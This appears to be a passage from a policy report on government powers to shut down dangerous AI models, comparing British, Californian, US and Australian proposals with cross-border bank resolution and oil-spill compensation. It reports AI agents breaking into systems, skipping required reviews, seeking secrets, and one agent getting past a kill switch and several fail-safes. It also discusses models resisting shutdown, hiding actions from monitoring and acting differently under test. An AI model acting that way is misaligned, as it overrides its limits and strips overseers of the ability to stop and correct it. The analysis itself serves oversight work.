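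Smith also warns that regulation could delay British access to new models, which defenders need to find software flaws. Research she cites from the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. But these figures predate the clause, and a power that applies only after an incident gives a company less reason to delay a release than a requirement for prior approval. Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it.

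The limits of that scrutiny became clear in late November, when the House of Commons debated the bill with the Lords' changes. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would capture, and he replied that he might have to write to her. The clause would seem to cover an agent breaking into a British water company's computers, much as OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, and disrupting them. Miller's company found its own agents skipping required reviews and trying to fetch secrets from live systems. Miller objects that the clause ignores such near misses, which companies would report voluntarily, if at all.

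The bill had not become law at the time of that debate. The government also had not accepted Lord Birt's proposal in the Lords for a single cyber resilience regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* notes that twelve regulators currently enforce the rules in their own sectors. If one model failed in hospitals, power stations and airports at the same time, several regulators would have to agree on a response.

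### California's proposal

In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. He warned in his veto letter that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* reports. In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, he issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill, including the "kill switch", according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

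The order led to an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with the state's Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. Newsom presented it in Washington two days later as a template for federal law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

Under the proposal, the developer would be responsible first for containing its model. State officials would step in only if the company could not or would not do so, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports. The officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. According to UA.News, they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The company could challenge their order and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime,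 but would have to obey it immediately and until a court suspended it.

Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. A fixed expiry date, which the Cato Institute wants for all emergency powers, would further protect the company, because officials who have just shut down a popular service may be slow to admit that the danger is over.

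To prepare for a shutdown order, the report also recommends requiring developers to show that they can shut their models down. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even these limits would not have helped in the attack on Hugging Face, because it was over before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

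Independent auditors could supply some of the evidence. The state would license them, and they would have access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. But companies now choose and pay their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. An auditor whose findings could take a client's main product offline would need this independence more than one who only writes an annual review.

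None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December. Newsom wants his administration to draft a bill within 30 days of his announcement on 23 November, and the legislature to pass it before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised that from January he will work with the legislature on the recommendations.

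In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that California is better placed to act than Congress, because the governor and the legislature broadly agree and the companies could not move all their researchers out of the state in a few months. He considers a court challenge a bigger danger to the plan than a federal law overriding it. A developer might argue that one American state should not be able to stop a service used across the country and abroad. California could reply that it was only directing what a company does from its offices in the state.

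A foreign government would gain from this power only if California knew about the harm abroad and counted it. A bill could easily be read as protecting only Californians, so host states have an interest in a clause that includes deaths and damage anywhere. They also have an interest in receiving warnings, but current state law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports about the internal use of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know. California would need an exception to this rule, which protects sensitive information, before it could warn a foreign government whose hospitals were at risk.

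### Bills in Congress and the Australian parliament

The federal government can already restrict foreigners' access to a model, as it did to Anthropic in June, but a general shutdown power would need a new law. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

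The bill's triggers are things investigators could look for. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify. These thresholds are much lower than those in California's SB 53, and the signs of lost control would count even if no one had been harmed.

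But the bill covers only systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. An unreleased internal model like the one in the Medicare portal earns nothing by itself, so it might not be covered unless the law counted it together with the company's commercial models.

On 19 November the US House members Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". States could still adopt stronger protections, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, was also reworking the FRONTIER Act, which would expand incident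 reporting and override only weaker state laws. The bill mainly concerns disclosure and audits. Also in November, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a narrower power. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could suspend a model. The model would have to pose an imminent danger of harm on the scale of SB 53's threshold, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model's escape from control. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such limits, but it has also experienced government action without them, when it lost its two newest models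 to a Commerce Department letter that no judge had approved.

In Australia, the independent MP Andrew Gee introduced the AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill on 7 September, before the government disclosed the Medicare breach. It would pause the construction of new AI data centres, require a shutdown mechanism in certain advanced systems and allow the government to intervene in serious cases. The Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* reports that parliament has not scheduled further debate on the bill.

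| Proposal | Condition for an order | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's amendment, Britain | "Catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security | Minister | Government did not endorse it |
| California's report | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of lost control | State officials | Needs legislation |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US | Listed signs of lost control, or ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland security secretary | Introduced in July |
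| SAFE AI Act, US | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government | Outline only |
| Anthropic's draft, US | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Company proposal |
| Gee's bill, Australia | "Serious circumstances" | Government | No further debate scheduled |

### What a shutdown order has to reach

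A popular model runs as many identical copies at once, often on servers in several countries. The developer's engineers control most of these copies from their own offices. This gives the developer's home state an advantage, because an order to a company in San Francisco can stop servers in Dublin or Singapore. But cloud companies that sell access to the model, outside testing firms and whoever stores the backups may also hold copies. The order has to cover them directly or require the developer to make them comply.

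Officials will usually want to stop the model without deleting it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the developer to preserve the weights and operating records, because investigators need them to find out what went wrong and customers may need the service back. Someone could steal the stored weights or use them to restart the model. Keeping them on a machine with no network connection would reduce that risk.

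Stopping the model does not undo what an agent has already done. An agent combines a model with ordinary software that carries out the model's instructions on other computers. Once the model stops answering, that software gets no new instructions, but a program that the agent has installed on a victim's server can keep running. The victim or the victim's government then has to remove it, and they may be in a different country from the company that received the order.

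How quickly anyone can act depends on contracts with cloud companies. Al Bayan describes California's plan for containment protocols, which developers would prepare with their cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and limit access. Such a protocol should specify whose instructions the provider will obey and how its staff can verify them. Otherwise an engineer will be reluctant to disconnect a major customer because of a phone call from someone claiming to work for the governor. The provider also needs legal protection in case the customer sues it for breach of contract.

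If the developer refuses to act or has lost control, officials can instead order a data centre to disconnect the machines running the model from the network or cut their power, even if no one understands what the model is doing. The order may also disrupt unrelated businesses that rent machines in the same building. To avoid this, the operator needs to know which machines run the model and be able to isolate them, which is the practical reason for the equipment and exercises in Sobel's amendment.

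A government also has to know which data centre to contact. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced in November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. The aim is to prevent smuggling to China, but the same records could help a government find the servers running a model in an emergency if Nvidia or the cloud companies agreed in advance to share them.

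Governments could also limit compute without cutting it off. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a company to reduce the computing power behind a model. California's report recommends that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research, and that the state be able to cap it if models designing their own successors create a catastrophic risk. A cap would be harder to enforce than a complete stop because, from outside the building, chips running automated research look much like chips doing other work. The state would therefore depend on the company's records and its auditors.

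### Would switching off a model in Britain help?

The Cabinet Office's objection is weakest when the dangerous model runs on servers in Britain. The government has enforcement jurisdiction over those servers, and stopping them would protect victims in every country the model was attacking. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, made this point in support of Sobel's amendment, giving the example of attackers using British data centres. The developer or attacker might restart the model abroad, but even a few hours' interruption could give victims time to disconnect their systems. Ministers might be able to order some of these shutdowns under the bill's general power to direct data centres during a national security threat. If so, the government could confirm this publicly and rehearse shutdowns with operators.

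When the servers are abroad, a British order's effect depends on how the model is causing harm. Suppose a hospital in Leeds has given an agent running in Virginia the passwords to its patient records, and the agent starts corrupting them. Disconnecting the agent at the hospital ends the damage there, and a direction to other hospitals could prevent the same damage to their records. Blocking the developer's service in Britain would also stop British criminals from using it, at least until they found a way around the block.

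A block would do almost nothing against an agent that breaks in from outside, as OpenAI's did in Australia, because such an agent does not need British customers. The victim can try to block its connections one by one, but only the developer, its cloud provider or the home state can stop it at the source. The Cabinet Office is right that Britain cannot simply turn AI off in such cases. This is a reason to get California or Washington to accept urgent British requests, but the October clause does not provide for that.

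The objection is strongest once the weights are public. According to Al Bayan, even California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. A government could order local data centres to stop running a particular model. This would matter for the largest models, which need expensive hardware, but smaller models can run almost anywhere. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions Anthropic's warning that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres. Patching software and disconnecting vulnerable systems would protect people from such a worm better than any shutdown order.

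A domestic shutdown power would therefore be incomplete, as the British objection implies, but Clement-Jones did not deny this when he called the power a last resort. That is not a reason for the government to lack a clear power over servers on its own territory. Cost would be a better reason to refuse, since operators would have to install equipment and run exercises for an emergency that may never start in a British data centre. The government has not published an estimate that would let Parliament judge that cost.

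### Triggers and judges

It is hard to set a shutdown trigger that fires neither too late nor too easily. Suppose that shutting down a model for a day costs its customers $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the danger is real. The expected benefit exceeds the cost whenever the probability of danger is above 5 per cent. But at exactly 5 per cent, 19 of every 20 shutdown orders would turn out to be unnecessary, and the public would probably demand the power's repeal long before 20 had been issued.

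California's requirement for "compelling evidence" would avoid most of those false alarms, but it would also leave some serious risks unaddressed. If officials could prevent the same damage by disabling only the model's ability to act on other computers, at a cost of $5 million a day, the measure would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.5 per cent. A law could therefore allow a short restriction like this on reasonable suspicion and require compelling evidence only for a full shutdown. California's rule about the least restrictive measure is similar, but the report applies the high standard of evidence to every order.

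Bureau of AI, a site for risk managers, objects that officials would have to decide under pressure what terms such as "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" mean. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids much of this problem by listing specific behaviours. But a list can miss a new kind of failure, and some of the listed behaviours are common in harmless tests where researchers try to make a model resist shutdown. A workable trigger would require both a listed behaviour and some evidence that the model can cause harm outside the laboratory. It would also allow for unforeseen cases, but with a higher standard of proof.

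The proposals also differ on when a judge becomes involved. Sobel's amendment would give data centres notice, where time allows, so that they could go to court first. California's proposal would let the company go to court only after the state had acted. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's order before any suspension. It would give an auditor who finds an imminent danger up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, so three days could pass before officials begin to prepare their case.

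Prior approval protects companies better against political misuse, which matters after the disputed American order in June. It can be quick if officials have already drafted the application and a judge is on call at night. But the judge would then have to rely on evidence the government gathered in a few hours, perhaps without hearing from the company. California's approach works better against a fast-moving attack, provided a court reviews the order within days. Legislators could combine the two by letting officials act alone for 48 hours and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

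### False alarms, failed switches and dependent services

The November outages in the United States show how a false alarm might arise. Americans had trouble catching flights, sending emails and logging into bank accounts, and many suspected AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that federal officials attributed the disruptions to separate technical failures, and that lawmakers were sceptical. A governor with a shutdown power would have been under pressure to use it against some model. Requiring evidence linking the harm to a particular model would have helped the governor resist that pressure, and publishing the evidence afterwards would make future orders easier to trust.

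A shutdown procedure may also fail when someone uses it. Tom's Hardware reports that an OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and got past several fail-safes before staff stopped it manually. Bureau of AI uses the term "paper control" for an order that nobody can execute. This concern is close to Newsom's own objection in 2024, and it is the best argument for insisting on tests.

California's report recommends that independent technical bodies regularly test shutdown procedures, including whether a model can resist being switched off or copy parts of itself to other servers. A developer can limit the disruption to customers by testing one region or one group of servers at a time. Because a model that recognises a test might behave differently in a real emergency, the final step should be one the model cannot influence, such as a technician physically disconnecting the machines.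 Customers also need their own shutdown procedure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that use AI agents to be able to "pull the plug" on them quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

A successful shutdown can still hurt the people who depend on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the developer to notify affected users where possible, and officials could direct it to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would help only if it didn't have the same fault. A hospital that relies on AI for critical work would be safer with a second supplier or a manual procedure that its staff have practised. Either would cost money, and a hospital that has never lost the service may not see the need.

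Customers abroad are more exposed, because the officials who order a shutdown do not answer to them. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, argues that reliance on foreign technology has already given other governments a kill switch over British infrastructure. In a survey by Proton, 74 per cent of businesses in Britain and elsewhere in Europe worried about losing access to cloud services. Both companies sell alternatives to American technology and benefit from this concern, but Anthropic's customers did lose access in June.

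If California passes its proposal, a British hospital could lose access to a model because of an order that no British official had seen. California could reduce the harm by warning host states when it issues the order and telling them which services might fail. The British government can prepare without any power over the developer by asking each operator of an essential service which models it uses, how long it can work without them and what it would switch to.

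## How regulators prepare for the failure of an international bank

When a large international bank fails, officials in its home state make decisions that can close services and wipe out investments in other countries. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments agreed on how home and host states should prepare for this together. Their agreement is the most complete existing arrangement for a cross-border crisis at a single company. It gives host states a chance to read the home state's order before it takes effect, which British officials would not have under California's shutdown proposal.

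The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a group of central bankers, regulators and finance officials from the largest economies, set the standard for "resolution" in 2011. Resolution means managing a failing bank so that its vital services continue and its shareholders and investors, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses. The latest edition of the standard, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), keeps the original twelve requirements. The FSB cannot bind countries, so each one has to write the requirements into its own law.

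### Powers, plans and a standing group

Each country should give one or more authorities the power to take over a failing bank. The authority can replace the managers, override the shareholders, sell the business or move its essential parts to a temporary "bridge" bank. It can also carry out a bail-in, cancelling the existing shares and turning some of the bank's debts into new shares. The bank then owes less, and some of its lenders become its owners. For a short time, such as two business days, the authority can stop other companies from ending their contracts with the bank merely because the authority has intervened.

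The authority should act once a bank is no longer viable, or probably soon won't be, and has no reasonable prospect of recovery, without waiting for the bank's debts to exceed its assets. The FSB also wants courts to award compensation to people wronged by measures the authority took in good faith, instead of reversing those measures, because the sale of a bank is hard to undo a year later.

For each of the largest international banks, the home state and the most important host states maintain a crisis management group. Its members are those states' supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and deposit guarantee bodies. Smaller banks do not need one, according to *FSB Key Attributes*, a summary by the Bank for International Settlements.

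The members also sign a cooperation agreement specific to that bank. It sets out what each authority does before and during a crisis, what information they share and which national laws allow them to share it. The home authority and the hosts promise to inform and consult each other before taking any significant step. Senior officials meet at least once a year to review the strategy. The text can stay confidential, but the public should know that the agreement exists.

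The bank writes a recovery plan, which lists ways it could save itself. The authorities write a resolution plan in case it can't. They identify the services that must continue, choose the powers they would use and look for obstacles. If the bank's structure is an obstacle, they can make it reorganise while it is still healthy. They can also require its contracts with suppliers to stay in force during a resolution, so that a software company, for example, cannot stop serving the bank.

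A Swiss regulator's order has no automatic force in New York, so the FSB asks every state to have a fast procedure for giving effect to foreign measures, either by recognising them or by taking matching measures under local law. A host state can make its help conditional on fair treatment of creditors. It may also act alone in exceptional cases, when the home state does nothing or disregards the host's financial stability, but it should notify and consult the home authority first.

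### Placing the parent's money abroad

None of this works unless the bank has enough money to absorb its losses, and has it in the right country. The FSB's *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Principles and Term Sheet* (2015) deals with the amount. TLAC consists of shares and debts on which an authority can impose losses when a bank fails. A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Finalized Total Loss Absorbing Capacity Standard* gives the minimum as 16 per cent of the bank's risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18 per cent later. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counted more heavily.

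The same standard requires the parent company to commit some of these resources to its important foreign subsidiaries. The FSB's *Guiding Principles on the Internal Total Loss-absorbing Capacity of G-SIBs* (2017) calls this form of pre-positioning "internal TLAC".

An annex to the FSB's 2016 consultation draft of those principles contains the detailed rules. A subsidiary qualifies if it accounts for more than 5 per cent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, operating income or total exposures, or if the crisis management group considers it essential to the bank's critical functions. After consulting the home authority, the host authority sets the amount at 75 to 90 per cent of what the subsidiary would need if it stood alone.

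For example, a subsidiary with about 56 billion of risk-weighted assets would need 10 billion of loss-absorbing capacity on its own, at the 18 per cent minimum. The parent has to place between 7.5 and 9 billion of this in the subsidiary. It can keep the remaining 1 to 2.5 billion, but must have it readily available for whichever subsidiary needs it. The FSB's *Review of the Technical Implementation of the Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Standard* (2019) describes how the main host authorities used this range at the time.

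| Host | Share in 2019 | Amount placed, if the subsidiary needs 10 billion alone |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 90%, fixed by law | 9 billion |
| United States | About 89%, fixed by regulation | 8.9 billion |
| Hong Kong | 75%, which the regulator can raise to 90% | 7.5–9 billion |
| Britain, Singapore | Decided for each bank | 7.5–9 billion |

The money is the parent's investment in the subsidiary, partly as shares and partly as loans that the subsidiary repays only after its ordinary debts. Suppose the parent has put in 4 billion as shares and 5 billion as loans, and the subsidiary loses 4 billion. The shares are now worthless. The host authority turns the loans into new shares, which gives the subsidiary 5 billion of capital. The parent takes the loss, and the subsidiary stays open without entering insolvency proceedings.

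The host authority usually needs the home authority's consent to convert the loans. Under the American and Hong Kong rules, it can convert them if the home authority has not objected within 24 hours. If the home authority objects, the host authority can still use its own resolution powers on the subsidiary.

The 5 per cent tests measure a subsidiary's importance to the bank, so they can miss one that is important to its host country. A subsidiary might hold a third of a small country's deposits but account for only 2 per cent of the bank. That country has no claim to internal TLAC unless the crisis management group decides otherwise. A country where the bank operates through a branch also has no claim, because a branch is legally part of the parent.

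### Why a host state ring-fences

Suppose a bank operates in its home state and one host state. The parent holds a reserve of 10 billion. Either half of the business could lose 8 billion, but both are very unlikely to do so at once. As long as the reserve can move between the two states, it covers a loss in either one.

The host state's officials worry that the home state will keep the money in a crisis, since its ministers answer to voters at home and may fear further losses there. The host could instead ring-fence 5 billion now for its own residents. If the 8 billion loss then occurs in the host state, and the home state keeps the other 5 billion, the host is short by 3 billion. If it had trusted the home state, it would have been short by nothing if the home state sent the money, or by 8 billion if it refused. Ring-fencing therefore leaves a smaller expected gap if the host believes the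 chance of refusal is above 37.5 per cent (3 divided by 8).

This choice is reasonable for the host but collectively expensive. If an 8 billion loss occurs in the home state, the bank is 3 billion short there while 5 billion sits unused abroad. To cover that loss in either state without money from the other, the bank would need 8 billion in each, or 16 billion in total instead of 10.

Internal TLAC is a compromise between pooling and ring-fencing. The host gets most of the money beforehand, so it has less reason to seize assets in a crisis, and the parent keeps the rest to send where it is needed. The split affects whether the parent can cover an unexpectedly large loss at one subsidiary. A bank with 30 billion of TLAC might have three foreign subsidiaries, each of which would need 10 billion alone. If the parent gives each subsidiary 90 per cent of that amount, it places 27 billion and keeps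 3 billion. A subsidiary that unexpectedly needs 14 billion then has its own 9 billion plus the parent's 3 billion, and is 2 billion short even though the other two hold 18 billion between them. At 75 per cent, the subsidiary has 7.5 billion of its own and the parent has another 7.5 billion to send, which is enough.

So a lower percentage is better for the whole bank, provided that the hosts believe the parent will send the rest. In 2019 the FSB found that they had little reason to believe this, because no enforceable arrangements ensured that money held at the parent would reach a failing subsidiary. Hong Kong's regulator was willing to stay at 75 per cent if it saw a satisfactory arrangement, but had not yet said in detail what that would require. The EU and the United States had fixed their percentages, so a home authority could not get a lower one by earning their trust. The law firm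 Davis Polk had called the final guidance on internal TLAC "something of a disappointment" for missing a chance to foster mutual trust.

### Credit Suisse in March 2023

The crisis at Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, was the first serious test of these arrangements on a bank of its size. In the first half of October 2022, after rumours about its solvency spread on social media, customers and other institutions withdrew up to 12–15 billion Swiss francs (CHF) a day. The bank survived these withdrawals because it held CHF 230 billion in cash and assets it could easily sell.

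The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had begun intensive meetings of the bank's crisis management group that summer, according to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). Over the following months it valued the bank twice, drafted a resolution order and had it translated into English so that foreign authorities could prepare to recognise it. It also added two American regulators to the group, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the sale of shares and bonds. The SEC took some time to join because its commissioners first had to approve the cooperation agreement.

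By March, FINMA needed five days to prepare a resolution, down from between seven and ten. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in California that month had made investors nervous about banks, and on 15 March money began to pour out of Credit Suisse again. The bank asked the Swiss National Bank, the central bank, for CHF 50 billion. On the morning of Saturday 18 March, members of the crisis management group received near-final drafts of the resolution documents.

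On Sunday 19 March 2023, Switzerland announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take over Credit Suisse. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, has said that it would have put Credit Suisse into resolution that day if the two banks had not agreed.

| | Takeover by UBS | Prepared resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Received CHF 3 billion in UBS shares | Would have lost everything |
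| Riskiest bonds ("AT1"), face value about CHF 16 billion | Written off | Written off |
| Ordinary bail-in bonds | Not converted | Converted into shares |
| New central bank lending | Two facilities of up to CHF 100 billion each | CHF 100 billion facility with a state guarantee |
| Emergency legislation | Needed | Needed for the lending |

The government also promised to cover as much as CHF 9 billion of losses on certain Credit Suisse assets, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. Its emergency ordinances let the merger go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. Even the full set of resolution powers would not have allowed the government to bypass UBS's shareholders, since those powers cover only the shareholders of the failing bank.

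Taxpayers ended up paying nothing under the guarantee. Credit Suisse repaid the state-guaranteed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August. But the public carried the risk for almost five months, which the Key Attributes were supposed to prevent.

### Why Switzerland did not use the plan

FINMA's valuations suggested that, after a resolution, Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with capital worth about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, many times the usual requirement. However, the bank had met its capital requirements throughout and was failing because customers were leaving. The Swiss authorities doubted that customers would return to the same bank with new owners and a restructuring plan, but could expect them to trust UBS.

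They also feared that a bail-in would hurt other banks. It would have imposed losses on holders of more than CHF 50 billion of TLAC just after several American banks had failed, and might have scared investors away from bank bonds everywhere. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said she was not willing to let Switzerland experiment by being the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

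Others considered the danger smaller. The FSB cites 13 large investors who said market participants had expected a resolution and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank. A Swiss government-appointed expert group reported that most of the foreign authorities and private institutions it interviewed thought a global crisis much less likely than the Swiss authorities did. Those people were speaking months later, though, when they knew that markets had calmed down, and nobody can say what effect a bail-in would have had that Monday.

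Keller-Sutter's reason would apply to any minister in her position. The first government to use an untested plan takes the risk of failure at home, while every other government learns from the result, so a minister with a more familiar option will usually take it.

The authorities had also planned too narrowly. They had prepared a bail-in but not a sale through resolution, because they considered Credit Suisse too large and complex for a buyer to absorb. The bank was sold anyway, outside the resolution framework and under improvised rules. If the authorities had prepared a sale through resolution, they could have sold the bank and also imposed losses on shareholders and bondholders in the normal order.

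In this report's terms, the resolution plan was a prepared option, not a pre-commitment. The Key Attributes gave FINMA the power to impose losses on investors but did not oblige it to do so. The Swiss authorities could therefore choose the solution they thought would calm customers fastest. But when authorities have this choice, investors cannot know beforehand who will bear the losses, and they have less reason to restrain a bank that takes too many risks.

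### The obstacle in American securities law

Many of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds belonged to American investors. US law treats converting a bond into shares as a sale of securities, even if a foreign regulator orders it and the bond is in another currency and governed by another country's law. The bank issuing the shares must register them with the SEC, which requires audited accounts and a detailed prospectus, or qualify for an exemption.

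The most likely exemption required the bank itself to issue the new shares, give them only to existing bondholders and not pay anyone to persuade them to accept. The SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse had to rely on an opinion from its American lawyers. Even with an exemption, anti-fraud laws would have required the bank to give investors up-to-date financial information, which SEC staff thought would be difficult to compile over a weekend.

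FINMA worked out an approach that it expected to comply with both countries' laws and showed it to the crisis management group, so the obstacle does not explain why Switzerland chose the takeover. But a law unrelated to bank failures can obstruct an order that every regulator supports. The authorities found the problem only because they had gone through the planned order line by line with the agency responsible for that law, which had joined the group just four months earlier.

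### The review and the court

The FSB published its review of the episode in October 2023. It found that no material obstacle to a resolution had remained, and concluded that the framework was sound because the framework had given Switzerland a workable alternative. The FSB also said authorities should prepare several options for each bank, secure public lending in advance, rehearse their decisions and settle the securities-law questions earlier.

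The FSB was reviewing its own framework, in consultation with the authorities involved in the failures. Its evidence that the plan would have worked consists mainly of the state of the preparations and the host authorities' statements that they were ready. This is good evidence that the documents were ready, but weaker evidence of how customers would have behaved. The episode also didn't test whether home and host states would have shared losses fairly, because the takeover kept the foreign subsidiaries running and no host had to depend on Switzerland for money.

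The crisis management group was also too small. When Switzerland wrote off the AT1 bonds while paying shareholders CHF 3 billion, investors wondered whether other countries would treat such bonds the same way. Authorities in Britain, Hong Kong and the EU had to issue statements to reassure them. The FSB recommends telling countries outside the group in good time if a failure could affect them, even indirectly, starting with those whose markets open first on Monday.

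FINMA had based the write-off on the bonds' terms, which provided for one if the bank received public support. In October 2025, more than two and a half years after the write-off, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA's order had lacked a sufficient legal basis. FINMA said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. The FSB recommends that courts award compensation instead of reversing an authority's measures, but that recommendation was written for resolution, and Switzerland had acted outside resolution. The long wait for a ruling strengthens the case for preparing legal powers in advance.

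The emergency lending was better prepared. Officials had already drafted an amendment to the Banking Act that would create a public lending facility for banks in resolution. Parliament had not passed it, but the government could turn the draft into an emergency ordinance within days.

### What an AI developer has in common with a bank

Much of the bank arrangement consists of people and paperwork, which governments could copy for an AI developer at little cost. They could set up a group for each leading company, sign an agreement on who informs whom, and remove the confidentiality rules that prevent officials from sharing what they know. Under a bank-style agreement, the home authority would have had to tell Australia about the Medicare breach as soon as it knew. This report later uses a hypothetical case to examine how such a group might work in an incident.

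Countries would also benefit from recognising each other's orders. If California ordered a developer to stop a model running on rented servers in Ireland, the data centre's operator might hesitate to obey. An Irish procedure for giving effect to such orders within hours would remove that doubt, and Ireland could set conditions, such as advance warning to its hospitals. Countries could also adapt the American and Hong Kong rule on silence, so that a host's official testers can examine a model unless the home state objects within 24 hours.

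The review of American securities law suggests a further exercise, in which regulators could show a draft shutdown order to every agency with relevant rules and ask whether the developer could lawfully comply. They might find, for example, that a privacy law prevents the developer from handing over logs.

A developer usually cannot divide control of a model among subsidiaries the way a bank can divide money. Once a parent bank has placed 9 billion in a host state, the host can use it even if the home state objects, and nobody else can use the same 9 billion. Copying model weights costs almost nothing, so a developer could give a copy to every host state. But no copy would give its holder any power over the other copies, and each would be another target for thieves.

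Sharing the power to shut down a model is no easier. If any one of five host states could stop the model everywhere, it could cut off hospitals in the other four. If all five had to agree, one could block a shutdown that the others urgently needed. There is no equivalent of giving each host 75 per cent. The closest approach is for the developer to run separate servers for each region and let the host state shut those down, though this would not stop an attack from outside the region.

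Some of what a host state needs from a developer can be divided among countries, including technical staff, copies of logs, reserved computing power and financial security. A host could require the developer to keep these in its territory, and if it doubted the home state, it would have the same reason to do so as a bank regulator. The American suspension of foreign access in June 2026 gave host states good reason for doubt. But ring-fencing would have the same drawbacks as it does in banking. A developer with a few dozen experts on its most dangerous model would have too few to station in 20 countries, and if it did spread them out, most would be in the wrong place in an emergency.

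TLAC also differs in purpose from a fund for victims. It makes investors pay for a bank's losses so that the bank's services keep running, and does not compensate outsiders whom the bank has harmed. Oil shipping offers a better model for compensating them.

Bank regulators also have more time. FINMA had months of warning, and even its shortened preparation took five days, longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face. Regulators receive regular figures on capital and cash, which show when a bank is in trouble, but no comparable figure shows that a developer is losing control of a model. An AI crisis group would therefore have to complete most of its work before the first sign of trouble and be able to meet within an hour.

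The bargain between states may be the hardest part to copy. The United States is home to some of the world's largest banks and host to many others, so it has reason to treat foreign regulators as it wants them to treat its own. In 2019, ten of the 21 important foreign subsidiaries, or groups of them, that authorities had identified for internal TLAC were in the United States, although the EU and Japan had not finished their lists. With frontier AI, the United States is mainly a home state. A country like Australia has no developer of its own, so it would have to offer something else in return, such as access to its market or data centres, or help with investigating incidents.

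## Oil-spill insurance and funds as a model for holding money in advance

A tanker can fly one country's flag, belong to a company in a second and spill its oil on the coast of a third. People on that coast would have little chance of collecting damages from a foreign shipowner, especially if the sunken tanker was its only valuable asset. Governments therefore require owners to prove that they have insurance before their ships enter port, and make oil companies pay for much of the damage that insurance does not cover. Unlike internal TLAC, this money goes to people outside the company.

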